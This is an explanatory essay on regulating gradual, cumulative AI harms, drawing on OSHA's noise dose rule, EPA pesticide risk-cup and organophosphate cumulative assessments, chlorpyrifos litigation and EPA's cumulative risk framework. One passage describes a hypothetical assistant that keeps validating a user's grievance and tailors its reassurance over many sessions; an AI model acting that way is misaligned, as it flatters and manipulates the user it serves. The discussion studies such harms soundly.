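# Regulating gradual, cumulative AI harms alongside sudden, severe ones

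## Gradual and sudden harm, and the rules written for each

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people suddenly or gradually. Sudden harm comes from a single event, such as someone using an AI system to break into a power grid or make a poison. Gradual harm comes from many ordinary uses, none of which looks dangerous alone. A person may rely on a chatbot a little more each week, or a small bias in a widely used system may slightly disadvantage many people. Governments and AI companies have written most of their firm safety limits for sudden, severe harm and have fewer rules for harm that accumulates. Regulators of noise, pesticides and pollution have dealt with cumulative harm for decades, so their methods are an obvious place to look for tools.

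### One hazard, two kinds of limit

Workplace noise can damage hearing suddenly or gradually. A gunshot near the ear can mechanically injure the inner ear in less than a second, while a loud machine may have no noticeable effect in an afternoon but destroy much of a worker's hearing over years. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates both kinds of harm through a single rule, section 1910.95 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

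For steady noise the rule works like a daily budget. The table of limits in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, the government's online text of the rule, allows eight hours a day at 90 dBA (decibels adjusted to the sensitivity of the human ear), four hours at 95, two at 100 and one at 105. Each extra 5 dBA halves the time. Most workers hear several levels in a day, so the employer adds up how much of each allowance a worker has used:

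D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ)

D is the dose in percent, C is the number of hours the worker spends at one noise level, and T is the number of hours the rule allows at that level. Suppose a worker spends four hours at 90 dBA, where the rule allows eight, and two hours at 95 dBA, where it allows four. Each period uses half the time allowed at that level, so the dose is 100 × (4/8 + 2/4) = 100 percent. Neither period exceeds its own limit, but another half hour at 95 dBA would raise the dose to 112.5 percent and put the employer in breach.

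The rule contains four numerical limits, and they differ in legal force.

| Limit | What it controls | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 100% dose (90 dBA over eight hours) | Build-up over a day | Binding: the employer must bring the exposure down |
| 50% dose (85 dBA over eight hours) | Build-up over a day | Binding: the employer must monitor noise, test hearing yearly and offer free protectors |
| 115 dBA | Very loud noise | Binding beyond a quarter of an hour; the government and an employer have disputed whether it is also a ceiling for shorter bursts |
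| 140 dB peak | Blasts and impacts | Advisory |

The 140 dB line for impact noise looks most like an absolute prohibition, but the rule's wording is that exposure "should not" exceed that peak, where elsewhere it uses "shall". OSHA (2018) nonetheless told an employer that noise above the line was "not allowable". OSHA (2025) then told another company that, because of the word "should", the 140 dB peak is not in itself a permissible exposure limit. The agency still treats such noise as a serious hazard. It reasons that a worker on an indoor firing range will probably reach the 50 percent dose within minutes, so an inspector can cite the employer for the dose.

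The parties disputed the 115 dBA line in *Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel Corp*, a case before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations. A steelworker had heard six bursts of noise between 122 and 127 dBA, lasting 47 seconds in all. The Secretary of Labor argued that any noise above 115 dBA is excessive, however short. The company answered that 115 dBA was not a ceiling and that the government had to weight each burst by its length. The choice between these readings decides the case, because the bursts add up to only about 22 percent of a daily dose under the allowed times that OSHA now lists for those levels.

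A separate cap on blasts is useful because the dose calculation undercounts noise that injures at once. When OSHA wrote the calculation in 1981, it told employers to count only sound between 80 and 130 dB, because the meters of the time could not measure reliably outside that range. A gunshot can peak above 160 dB. The noise rule is therefore stricter about accumulated exposure than about sudden peaks, the reverse of the usual balance in AI policy.

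### Terms

Acute harm comes from one identifiable event, such as a poisoning or an attack. Cumulative harm builds up over repeated interactions, each of which looks acceptable alone. Diffuse harm affects many people slightly, so few individual cases stand out. A harm can be cumulative without being diffuse (one machinist goes deaf over twenty years) or diffuse without being cumulative (a million people each lose a dollar once). Kolt (2024) points out that the organizations that build AI systems do not bear diffuse harm themselves, and so have limited reason to install adequate safeguards against it.

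A bright-line rule sets a fixed limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. Such a rule can apply to gradual harm as well as sudden harm, though people tend to associate it with sudden harm. Noise rules, for example, can set fixed limits on both cumulative exposure (a 100 percent noise dose) and peak sound level (140 dB).

"Cumulative" has different meanings in writing on AI and in US environmental regulation. Writers on AI use it, or the variant "accumulative", for harm that builds up over time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses "cumulative risk" for the combined risk from several substances or other stressors, such as a group of pesticides that act on the body in the same way. It calls the total exposure to one substance through food, water and use in the home "aggregate exposure". A year of flattery from one chatbot would be a cumulative harm in the AI literature,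 but that alone would not make it a cumulative risk in the EPA's sense.

### Why gradual harm goes unnoticed

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that AI safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect". They say people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They trace this neglect to salience, attribution and measurement.

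Salience is the most obvious of these. Anyone can picture an engineered pandemic, and a tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to colleagues. A slow change in a user's confidence or willingness to hear other views gives the tester nothing similar to show.

Gradual harm is hard to attribute to an AI assistant because a user's life outside the conversation also affects them. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, their use of it may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. OSHA faces the same difficulty with hearing loss, which can also come from aging or noise outside work. The agency requires employers to test each exposed worker's hearing within six months of the first exposure at the 50 percent dose and every year after that. Employers may correct the results for aging, and a physician may find that a loss is unrelated to the job. Outside research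 trials, nobody measures a person's judgment or friendships before they start using a chatbot.

Gradual harm is also difficult to measure. A test of an AI system's outputs has a target behavior and a scoring procedure that others can repeat, but to study a change in people, researchers must first choose an outcome, a period, a starting point and a size of change that matters. Averages can hide harm to a subgroup, while a careless search through subgroups produces false findings. OSHA settled these choices for noise by defining a "standard threshold shift" as an average worsening in hearing of 10 dB or more at three specified frequencies in either ear, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

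Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and avoids prohibited content. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account, learns which explanations the user accepts and tailors its reassurance to them. A reviewer would pass any single reply, but would need to assess whether the exchange as a whole encourages reflection or makes other explanations harder to consider.

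They present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that every system produces it. They also caution against treating long use as harm in itself, because repetition helps people learn and a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. An evaluator therefore has to name an adverse outcome and show its connection to the use of AI. A limit on conversation length, the nearest thing to a noise budget, would miss several of the mechanisms that worry them, such as an assistant carrying personal details from one setting into another.

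OSHA's total for noise exposure does not depend on the order of the hours, but Li and colleagues point out that order can change the result of a conversation. A request may persuade more once trust has developed, and a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. If they are right, simply adding up small exposures will misstate the harm even when every exposure is on record.

A skeptic should accept one part of the thesis without new data, because it is a point about inference. A tester who finds no unacceptable reply in a sample has learned something about replies, but cannot conclude that months of use are safe. The same is true of long sample conversations if the tester scores only the final answer. The claim that safety work in general neglects gradual harms is weaker, since Li and colleagues argue for it without surveying what developers test. They also anticipate the objection that long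 studies cost money and may delay useful products. They propose scaling the evidence to the role, so that a tool for one bounded task needs much less of it than a persistent personal adviser.

### Accumulation across a whole society

The same distinction appears in debates about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two hypotheses about how AI could cause such a catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system that humans cannot control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

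Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect. In her account, an initial disturbance spreads through connected systems, such as markets, elections and armed forces, and feedback amplifies it because a failure in one system adds to the load on others. Past some critical threshold, even a modest shock rapidly pushes them into a different state. She imagines a world in 2040 where AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights all feed one another. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related model in which harms such as disinformation and unemployment become much worse together than they would be separately, mainly because some of them weaken society's capacity to deal with the rest.

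Both philosophers aim to show that this kind of path is plausible enough to study, but neither estimates its probability. If institutions recover fully between disruptions, nothing accumulates and only the decisive hypothesis remains a concern. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility still rises overall. She leaves open where the critical threshold lies, suggesting that experts would have to set it from risk assessments, historical precedent and continuous monitoring. This is the central difficulty for a regulator, because nobody can set a limit safely below an unknown threshold. Rules against acute harm would still matter on the accumulative path, because it ends in a sudden event and those rules could remove some of the triggers.

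### Small harms and the law

Sylvia Lu of the University of Michigan Law School, in the draft *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2024), later published as *Regulating AI Harms* (2026), argues that harms from algorithms escape existing law because they are ubiquitous, intangible and prone to aggregate. For example, one tracking app may collect little information about a person, but data brokers can combine the records of many apps into a detailed picture of that person's life, even though no single act of collection seems harmful by itself.

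Lu finds that US privacy statutes mostly protect the data that a company collects directly from someone and often leave out what it infers by combining sources. US courts have been reluctant to recognize intangible or future injuries. The European Union banned manipulative AI practices only where "significant harm" is reasonably likely, and Lu thinks this test overlooks influence that grows over many small instances. Victims seldom know that anything has happened to them, so few complain, and regulators have little to investigate.

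Lu's footnotes complicate the American part of the argument. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has accepted since 1980 that minor harms to a large number of consumers can add up to a substantial injury. Federal law thus already has a concept of diffuse harm, at least for consumers. But the agency struggles to detect such harm, because companies keep their systems opaque and the injuries are hard to perceive. Causation is also hard to prove. Lu cites the link between social media and psychiatric disorders in teenagers as a leading example, and concedes that researchers have struggled to establish the cause.

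Lu's remedies are procedural: impact assessments that account for compounded harm, individual rights to opt in or out of certain AI systems, and duties to disclose. None of them sets a maximum level of exposure.

### The case for bright lines

Governments have begun to require audits and assessments of AI systems. *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards, Durrie et al., 2025) argues that the accountability practices that matter are legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, because these give organizations a real incentive to act responsibly. The argument is strong, since a company can file an assessment and carry on as before, but faces a penalty if it exceeds an enforceable limit.

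The most obvious merit of a fixed limit is clarity. Because the noise rule says "should" instead of "shall," the same agency interpreted one sentence in opposite ways within seven years. A fixed limit is also easier to enforce. If 115 dBA is a true ceiling, an inspector needs only one valid measurement above it and doesn't have to reconstruct the worker's day. With AI, a fixed limit would save inspectors even more work, because proving gradual harm would require them to examine a user's whole history.

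Fixed limits are also hard to trade away for a product's benefits. When the FTC decides whether a practice is unfair, it must ask whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. A popular product has large and visible benefits, while its gradual harms are uncertain and come late, so a regulator who weighs the two case by case will tend to favor the product. A fixed limit removes that case-by-case weighing, which matters most where the harm is irreversible. An annual hearing test can catch slow damage while there is still hearing left to protect, but it can't help someone standing beside an explosion. That is a good reason for AI companies' safety frameworks to concentrate on model abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and to require safeguards before anyone is harmed.

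Limits on single events fail when each event falls below the line. A limit on individual replies will never catch an assistant that validates a user's grievance for a year, and a stricter limit would block a great deal of harmless sympathy before it caught the pattern. A bright line against gradual harm has to apply to a running total, which requires a unit, an instrument to measure it and some evidence of how much is too much. For workplace noise, OSHA has the decibel, the dosimeter and the hearing test. Toxicologists measure chemicals in milligrams and use animal studies to derive a reference dose, the daily amount they judge safe over a lifetime.

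## Pesticide residues: how a lifetime limit is set and exposures are added up

Until 1996, a provision of US law called the Delaney Clause barred processed food from containing any residue of a pesticide that caused cancer in people or animals. *Happy 30-Year Anniversary FQPA!* (Aidala, 2026) describes problems with the rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the clause had to be applied literally, so tumors in laboratory animals were enough to ban a residue even if regulators had ample evidence that those tumors were irrelevant to people. The clause could also block a new pesticide that regulators considered safer than the old ones it would have replaced.

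Congress took pesticides out of the Delaney Clause with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. Under the new standard, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Pesticide Residues in Food and Recent Actions on Chlorpyrifos*, the EPA may allow a residue only if there is "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure" to the pesticide. To apply that test, the agency calculates how much of the pesticide a person could take in every day for life without harm, mostly by division, and how much people take in from all sources together, mostly by addition.

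### From an animal study to a daily limit

Toxicologists usually start by feeding groups of rats different daily doses of the pesticide and comparing them with a group that gets none. In an invented example, the doses are 1, 5 and 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day). If the rats on 5 mg/kg/day develop a harmful effect and those on 1 mg/kg/day do not, the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is 1 mg/kg/day. According to EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects*, the distinction between harmful and harmless effects is not always clear-cut and depends on professional judgment.

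The NOAEL has two well-known flaws. It can only be one of the doses the experimenters chose to test, so in this example the effect might begin anywhere between 1 and 5 mg. It also tends to be higher in studies with few animals, because they are more likely to miss an effect, and a higher NOAEL produces a looser limit.

The newer benchmark dose method deals with both problems. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results from all the doses and use it to estimate the dose that would produce a small, fixed change, such as 10 percent. They often start from the lower end of the statistical range around that dose, so a noisier study leads to a stricter limit.

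Either way, the starting dose comes from a limited number of rats, and the EPA divides it by uncertainty factors before applying it to people. It divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. It may add further factors if important studies are missing. The 1996 act then requires one more factor of 10 to protect infants and children, which the EPA may change only if reliable data show that the resulting exposure will be safe for them. For the invented pesticide:

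1 mg/kg/day ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.001 mg/kg/day

A child who weighs 15 kg could take in 0.015 mg a day. The EPA calls this kind of limit a reference dose, though its pesticide office calls it a "population adjusted dose" once it has applied the children's factor. The definition in EPA (2023) covers the general population, including sensitive groups, but applies only to what people swallow.

Reference values like this one are uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, according to EPA's glossary of risk terms. EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) describes the agency's tenfold safety factors as "rules of thumb" that grew out of long experience rather than precise calculation. The method also assumes that a safe dose exists, which is not true of every pollutant.

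### One limit for a day, another for a lifetime

The workplace noise rule limits total daily exposure and sets separate limits for very loud sounds. The EPA makes a similar distinction for pesticides. It bases the chronic limit on studies in which animals received the pesticide repeatedly, and compares that limit with people's average exposure. It bases the acute limit on harm from a single dose, and compares that limit with the most that people are likely to take in on one day.

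The acute limit is usually higher than the chronic limit. For most organophosphates, the family of insecticides discussed below, the benchmark dose from single-dose studies is two to ten times the benchmark dose from repeated dosing. If a single-dose study of the invented pesticide gives a NOAEL of 5 mg/kg, dividing by the same 1,000 gives an acute limit of 0.005 mg/kg in a day, five times the chronic limit.

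Suppose a child eats a bowl of heavily sprayed grapes and takes in 0.003 mg/kg. That is three times the chronic limit, but it is not a concern if the child's long-run average stays under 0.001. Another child takes in 0.006 mg/kg on one day and exceeds the acute limit. Over a year, that day would raise an average of 0.0009 by less than 2 percent, leaving it below the chronic limit.

Regulators can sometimes set both limits from the same experiments. For GenX chemicals, a group of industrial compounds, EPA used the same information on hazard and dose to derive a lifetime reference dose and a separate one for shorter exposure.

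### Filling the risk cup

Aggregate exposure includes the pesticide people consume in food and drinking water, what they breathe in and absorb through the skin at home, and what toddlers swallow after touching a treated lawn. It excludes exposure at work, such as what a farmworker absorbs while spraying. Regulators call the total that the law allows the "risk cup" because the combined exposure from all uses of the pesticide has to fit inside it.

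The invented pesticide has a limit of 0.001 mg/kg/day, and its existing uses nearly fill the cup:

| Source | Exposure (mg/kg/day) | Share of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.0004 | 40% |
| Drinking water | 0.0003 | 30% |
| Home use | 0.0002 | 20% |
| Total | 0.0009 | 90% |

The manufacturer then asks to sell the pesticide for use on strawberries, which would add 0.0002 through food. That is a fifth of the allowance, but it would bring the total from all sources to 0.0011, or 110 percent, so the EPA cannot approve the request as it stands.

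To make room, the manufacturer could, for example, give up the home use, which would bring the total back to 0.0009. It could also show that the existing estimate is too high. Early estimates often assume that farmers treat the whole crop and that every item carries the maximum legal residue. If measurements in shops showed that the existing food uses contribute 0.0002 instead of 0.0004, the strawberries would fit without any change in what people eat.

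The manufacturer could also pay for studies of young animals. If the results led the EPA to cut the children's factor from 10 to 3, the limit would rise to about 0.0033 and all the uses, strawberries included, would fill only a third of the cup. This last option changes the result far more than the others, so a dispute over the children's factor can matter more to a pesticide's future than any dispute over how much of it people eat.

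A worker can wear a noise meter, but no one carries a device that totals the pesticide in their food, tap water and carpet, so the EPA enforces limits on products. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency has set tolerances, the maximum residues that may legally remain on particular foods, for more than 350 pesticide ingredients. The EPA also approves each pesticide's label, which tells farmers which crops they may spray, where and at what rate. It uses the lifetime limit to decide which tolerances and labels to allow. Inspectors can then test residues on food without measuring each person's total exposure.

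### More than thirty pesticides and one enzyme

If several pesticides harm the body in the same way, a child could stay under the limit for each one and still take in a harmful combination. The 1996 act therefore requires the EPA to consider the cumulative effects of chemicals that share a "common mechanism of toxicity", meaning that they cause the same effect in the same organ through essentially the same series of biochemical events.

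In 1999 the agency identified its first such group, the organophosphates. Nerve cells signal to one another with a chemical called acetylcholine, and an enzyme, acetylcholinesterase, clears it away. Organophosphates bind to the enzyme and block it, so acetylcholine builds up and keeps stimulating the nerves. At high levels, the effects include tremors, fatigue and nausea (EPA, 2024).

The act gave the EPA until August 3, 2006 to review every tolerance in force in August 1996. The agency published preliminary and revised assessments of the organophosphates in 2001 and 2002, and dated the final update July 31, 2006, three days before the deadline. The update covered more than thirty pesticides. It left out several others because the EPA expected no exposure to them through food, drinking water or the home, according to *Organophosphate Cumulative Risk Assessment; Notice of Availability* (2006).

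To add up exposures to different pesticides, the EPA first needed one effect that it could measure in the same way for all of them. It chose the loss of enzyme activity in the brains of female rats. Brain measurements show the harmful mechanism directly, while blood measurements are a substitute, and the brain results also varied less. Females were about as sensitive as males to most of the pesticides and more sensitive to three.

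When rats receive the same dose every day, the loss of enzyme activity grows for three to four weeks and then levels off. A comparison made before that point would depend on the day of measurement, so the EPA used only studies that lasted at least 21 days.

For each pesticide, the EPA fitted a curve to the data and found the dose that blocks 10 percent of the enzyme's activity. It preferred this benchmark dose to the NOAEL because the size of the effect at the NOAEL varies from one chemical to the next. Ten percent is close to the smallest change the studies could reliably detect, and the agency knew of no effects on function or behavior below that level.

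The agency then picked one pesticide, methamidophos, as the index chemical, the yardstick for the others. It had high-quality data for swallowing, skin contact and inhalation. The relative potency factor of any other pesticide is a ratio:

Potency factor = (benchmark dose of the index chemical) ÷ (benchmark dose of the pesticide)

A pesticide that needs only half the dose to block 10 percent of the enzyme has a factor of 2. Multiplying a person's exposure to each pesticide by its factor converts everything into equivalent amounts of the index chemical, which can then go into one sum. The numbers here are again invented:

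| Pesticide | Benchmark dose (mg/kg/day) | Potency factor | Exposure (mg/kg/day) | Exposure as index chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index chemical | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Pesticide B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Pesticide C | 0.02 | 5 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | 0.0008 |

Pesticide C makes up about 1 percent of the total by weight and a quarter of it by potency.

The EPA expresses the result as a margin of exposure, which is the benchmark dose of the index chemical divided by the combined exposure. Here it is 0.1 ÷ 0.0008 = 125. A larger margin is safer, and the EPA's target was at least 100, the product of the usual tenfold factors for differences between species and among people. This test is equivalent to dividing the benchmark dose by 100 to get a reference dose and checking that the combined exposure is no higher.

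In 2006 the agency considered whether tests of two of the pesticides on human volunteers could justify a smaller factor for the difference between rats and people. It proposed that neither study was suitable, and its Human Studies Review Board agreed.

The EPA applied the children's factor to each pesticide separately, by multiplying it into the potency factor. It had suitable studies comparing young and adult rats for 13 organophosphates, and it reduced the factor for 10 of them. The other organophosphates kept the full factor of 10.

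If pesticide B had no such study, its potency factor would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the combined exposure from 0.0008 to 0.0035. The margin would fall from 125 to about 29, far short of the target, even though pesticide B would be no more toxic than before. Under this method, missing data uses up some of the allowable exposure, which gives a manufacturer a good reason to pay for the study.

### When doses can be added

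A potency factor is a single number, so it works only if the ratio between two chemicals' potencies stays the same across the relevant range of doses. The chemicals must therefore have dose-response curves of similar shape as well as a common mechanism.

The EPA fitted an exponential curve to the organophosphates. In its simplest form, the enzyme activity that remains at a daily dose *d* is:

Activity = A × e^(−m·d)

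On an exponential dose-response curve, the activity remaining at dose *d* is A × e^(−*md*), where A is the activity with no exposure and *m* is the potency of the chemical. The dose that blocks 10 percent of activity is then about 0.105 ÷ *m*. For two chemicals with such curves, the ratio between the doses that cause equal inhibition is the same at 1, 10 or 20 percent inhibition. If the chemicals act together without otherwise affecting each other, the remaining activity is A × e^(−(m₁d₁ + m₂d₂)), so the doses add exactly after each is multiplied by its potency.

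The potency method can mislead when chemicals have dose-response curves of different shapes. Suppose two chemicals each block 10 percent of the enzyme at 1 mg, but at 0.1 mg the first blocks 1 percent and the second blocks 5 percent. A potency factor calculated at the 10 percent level would rate them as equal, even though the second has five times the effect at the lower dose, which is closer to what people get from food. EPA states in its description of the statistics that the method assumes doses add, at least at relatively low exposures. The agency's outside panel of scientific advisers reviewed the approach several times and, according to EPA, was "very supportive" of it in 2002.

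Most mixtures offer no such data, and for these risk assessors have a cruder tool, the hazard index:

Hazard index = E₁/R₁ + E₂/R₂ + … + Eₙ/Rₙ

E is the exposure to each substance and R is its reference dose. If exposures to three substances are 40, 50 and 30 percent of their limits, the index is 1.2. Each exposure is within its limit, but the index is above 1, the level at which assessors look more closely. The calculation for a worker's daily noise exposure uses the same sum.

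The hazard index needs only a reference dose for each substance, so assessors can calculate it quickly. However, reference doses are not measured on a common scale. One may be set to protect the liver and another the kidney, so assessors normally add only substances that affect the same organ or system. Uncertainty factors may also differ, for example 100 for one substance and 1,000 for another, so a substance with poor data counts for more in the sum than an equally toxic one with good data. An index of 2 does not mean twice the risk of an index of 1, and the index does not estimate how many people would fall ill. It works best as a screen for mixtures that need the more demanding assessment that the organophosphates received.

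### What the 2006 assessment found

Once it had potency factors, the EPA estimated how much people took in. For food, it used residues that the US Department of Agriculture had measured between 1994 and 2004, and a survey in which more than 20,000 people reported what they had eaten on two separate days. Consistent measurements of drinking water did not exist, so the agency modeled vulnerable water sources in seven regions. For the home, it modeled one worst-case region that combined the eight organophosphates still sold for household and public health use. Software then simulated individuals' exposure over a calendar year.

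The agency averaged exposures over a rolling 21 days to match the rat studies, in which the enzyme loss had leveled off after about three weeks. Comparing one day's peak with a dose that rats had received for weeks would exaggerate the danger. As a check, the EPA compared single-day exposures with single-dose data for the pesticides that contributed most through food, and concluded that acute cumulative risk was not a concern.

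The right period depends on the chemical. In 2011 the agency applied the potency method to 16 pyrethrins and pyrethroids, another family of insecticides. It compared their effects on rats' behavior and estimated exposure over 24 hours, according to a toxicity profile by ATSDR, the US health agency for toxic substances.

The main organophosphate results describe the 99.9th percentile, the exposure that only one simulated case in a thousand exceeds:

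| Group and source of exposure | Margin of exposure (target: 100) |
|---|---|
| Children aged 3–5, food, residue data from 1994–2004 | 99 |
| Children aged 3–5, food, residue data from 2000–2004 | 103 |
| Children aged 1–2, food, residue data from 2000–2004 | 111 |
| Youths aged 13–19, food, residue data from 1994–2004 | 300 |
| All groups, home uses | Above 150 |
| Young children in southern Florida, all sources, about 16 days a year | 61, or near 80 |

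Most of the total came from food. A few combinations of pesticide and crop accounted for much of it, including phorate on potatoes and two related pesticides, acephate and methamidophos, on beans, watermelons and tomatoes.

Two results fell short of 100. The EPA treated the 99 as no different from 100 in practice, which is reasonable because the 100 is itself built on factors of ten. The Florida result was more serious. The agency's summary gives a margin near 80 for children aged 1–2 in one place, but 61 for children aged 1–2 and 3–5 in another. The cause was phorate, a pesticide used by sugarcane growers that the model predicted would reach drinking water.

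The EPA argued that the model overstated the problem because it assumed all the growers sprayed on the same day and ignored dilution in larger bodies of water. Laboratory studies also suggested that chlorine would break phorate down within a day. These are good reasons to think the true margin was higher, but they don't establish how much higher. The agency ordered drinking water monitoring to confirm its view, but found "reasonable certainty of no harm" without waiting for the results.

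The EPA therefore did not treat the target of 100 as a strict cut-off. It wrote that it was wary of treating the 99.9th percentile as an "immutable, precise standard", and it checked how far down the distribution the margin reached 100. For the Florida children, that was somewhere between the 99.5th and 99.75th percentiles. This flexibility let the agency take account of how good each estimate was, but it also meant that the people who had built the assessment decided, after seeing the results, which shortfalls mattered.

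The pesticides came so close to passing largely because many of their uses had already gone. The EPA had spent years restricting organophosphates one at a time, and the 2006 totals took these changes into account:

| Pesticide | Uses withdrawn or due to end | Role in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Dimethoate | Seven crops in 2005: apples, broccoli raab, cabbage, collards, grapes, head lettuce and spinach | Produced the largest reductions in risk from food |
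| Azinphos-methyl | All remaining uses, under a June 2006 proposal for a phase-out by 2010 | Lowered exposure through drinking water |
| DDVP (dichlorvos) | The largest pest strips, foggers, lawn and garden treatments, and crack-and-crevice treatments, at the manufacturer's request in May 2006 | Brought risk from pest strips below the level of concern |

Azinphos-methyl was still on the market when the EPA published its totals, and the public had another week to comment on the phase-out. The agency calculated the risk both with and without the pesticide, but its main results assumed that it would be phased out.

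The law requires total exposure to be safe but doesn't specify which uses should be cut. In practice, manufacturers settled much of this by voluntarily cancelling uses.

### Chlorpyrifos, and organophosphates up to 2026

Chlorpyrifos shows how hard it is to choose which uses of a pesticide to end when nobody volunteers to give one up. It was one of the organophosphates that passed in 2006, when it counted toward the total only through food and water. Nine years later the EPA proposed to revoke its tolerances, mainly because of drinking water in small, heavily farmed watersheds. EPA (2015) explained that some uses posed no concern by themselves through food or water and became a problem only "when aggregated with all exposures". The calculation could show that total exposure was too high, but not which uses were to blame. The agency asked the public for information that might help it decide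 which uses to keep.

In 2017, under a new administration, the EPA declined to revoke the tolerances. In December 2020 it proposed allowing chlorpyrifos on 11 crops where it greatly benefited growers, but only in certain states and at limited rates. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cut this process short in April 2021 by ordering the agency to issue a final rule within 60 days, without further fact-finding. That August, *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (EPA, 2021) revoked all food tolerances for chlorpyrifos. When growers objected, the EPA (2022) defended the rule, arguing that combined exposure through food, water and the home exceeded safe levels.

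The legal dispute was about which uses to include in the sum. The EPA had added up every use that was then legal, found the total too high and revoked all the tolerances. The growers wanted it to keep the tolerances for the 11 crops it had itself proposed to retain. In November 2023 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, sided with the growers and restored the tolerances. The court called the rule "arbitrary and capricious" and said the agency could safely have retained some tolerances, as quoted in a letter to the EPA's administrator from the Office of Rep. Fischbach, a Minnesota Republican who wants to keep the pesticide available.

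Manufacturers have since given up nearly all other food uses, and in December 2024 the EPA proposed to revoke every tolerance except those for the 11 crops. The EPA estimated that this could cut farmers' use of chlorpyrifos by 70 percent from past levels. In *EPA Proposes Limited Ban on Chlorpyrifos Pesticide*, the environmental law group Earthjustice objected that the agency would not decide whether the 11 remaining uses were safe until 2026. The objection has force because the EPA had cleared the 11 crops using a 2020 assessment that it was already revising.

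EPA (2025) then reopened the proposal for comments and repeated its plan for an interim decision in 2026. Martin (2026) reported on November 9, 2026, that farmers could still use chlorpyrifos on the 11 crops and that the agency's review was continuing.

Some states and countries have moved faster. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos* lists five states that have prohibited the pesticide: California, Hawaii, New York, Maryland and Oregon. Countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that the United States has not ratified, agreed in 2025 to eliminate chlorpyrifos, with some exemptions. Their decision takes effect on December 16, 2026.

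Older organophosphates also turn up in products that the calculations leave out. In July 2026 the EPA ordered eight Atlanta-area businesses to stop selling Sniper, an unregistered insecticide that contains DDVP, according to the agency's *Agriculture News and Alerts*. The EPA's 2006 estimate of household exposure assumed legal, registered products, so anyone who sprayed Sniper at home had additional exposure that the estimate did not include.

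The most important doubt about chlorpyrifos is whether the organophosphate assessment measured the right effect. It measured only the loss of enzyme activity in the brain. Researchers have linked chlorpyrifos to effects on children's developing nervous systems, and if these occur at doses too low to block 10 percent of the enzyme, an exposure limit based on the enzyme is too high. The tenfold children's factor is the main protection against that possibility, and EPA has so far kept it for chlorpyrifos.

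A newer concern about chlorpyrifos is Parkinson's disease. Martin describes research in California farming communities in which people with the highest estimated long-term exposure were more than 2.5 times as likely to develop the disease as people without that exposure. This association does not prove that chlorpyrifos caused the disease. But a study that measures an enzyme in rats after a few weeks of dosing could not have detected a disease that takes decades to appear in people, however carefully the EPA added up the doses.

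## The EPA's cumulative risk framework, and lead as a pollutant with no safe level

The method the EPA used for organophosphates works only for chemicals that harm the body in the same way. People who live between a refinery and a highway may face several unrelated pollutants, noise and heat, and may have no doctor nearby. In 2003 the agency described a broader way to assess such combinations, but has rarely used it, mainly because unrelated stressors have no common unit. Lead, by contrast, can be measured precisely in a child's blood, but scientists have not found a dose below which it does no harm.

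### Starting from people instead of a chemical

In its early decades, the EPA controlled pollution at its source and mostly assessed one chemical at a time. The EPA's *Framework for Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2003) describes the pressure to change. In 1986, eleven Chicago-area community groups petitioned for an assessment of Southeast Chicago as a whole. In 1994, a presidential order directed federal agencies to consider multiple and cumulative exposures where practicable.

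A conventional assessment examines one chemical's effects on every group it reaches, while a cumulative assessment examines the combined effects of multiple stressors on one defined group, such as the residents of a neighborhood. A cumulative assessment must cover more than one stressor, so adding up exposure to a single pesticide from all its sources does not qualify. The assessor must also consider how the stressors act in combination, so listing the separate risks of ten chemicals is not enough.

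The EPA's definition of a stressor includes noise, car crashes and a lack of health care as well as chemicals. One reason to include non-chemical stressors is that they can change a chemical's effects. Toluene, a common solvent, can damage the ear and make noise more harmful. OSHA's daily noise dose counts only noise, so a worker who also breathes toluene could lose hearing while staying within the permitted dose. For some pairs of chemicals, the effect also depends on which exposure comes first, and Li and colleagues argue that order matters in conversations with an AI assistant too.

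Another reason is that people differ in how well they withstand harm. The framework describes four kinds of vulnerability: greater sensitivity, higher past or present exposure, less preparation, and less ability to recover. Two people with the same early cancer have different prospects if only one can get treatment.

### From a plan to a result

The framework has three phases. In the first phase, officials, scientists and affected residents agree on the purpose of the assessment, draw a diagram linking stressors to health effects (the "conceptual model") and write an analysis plan. In the second, analysts estimate exposures, look for interactions and predict the risks. In the third, they interpret the results, explain how reliable they are and check whether the work met its purpose.

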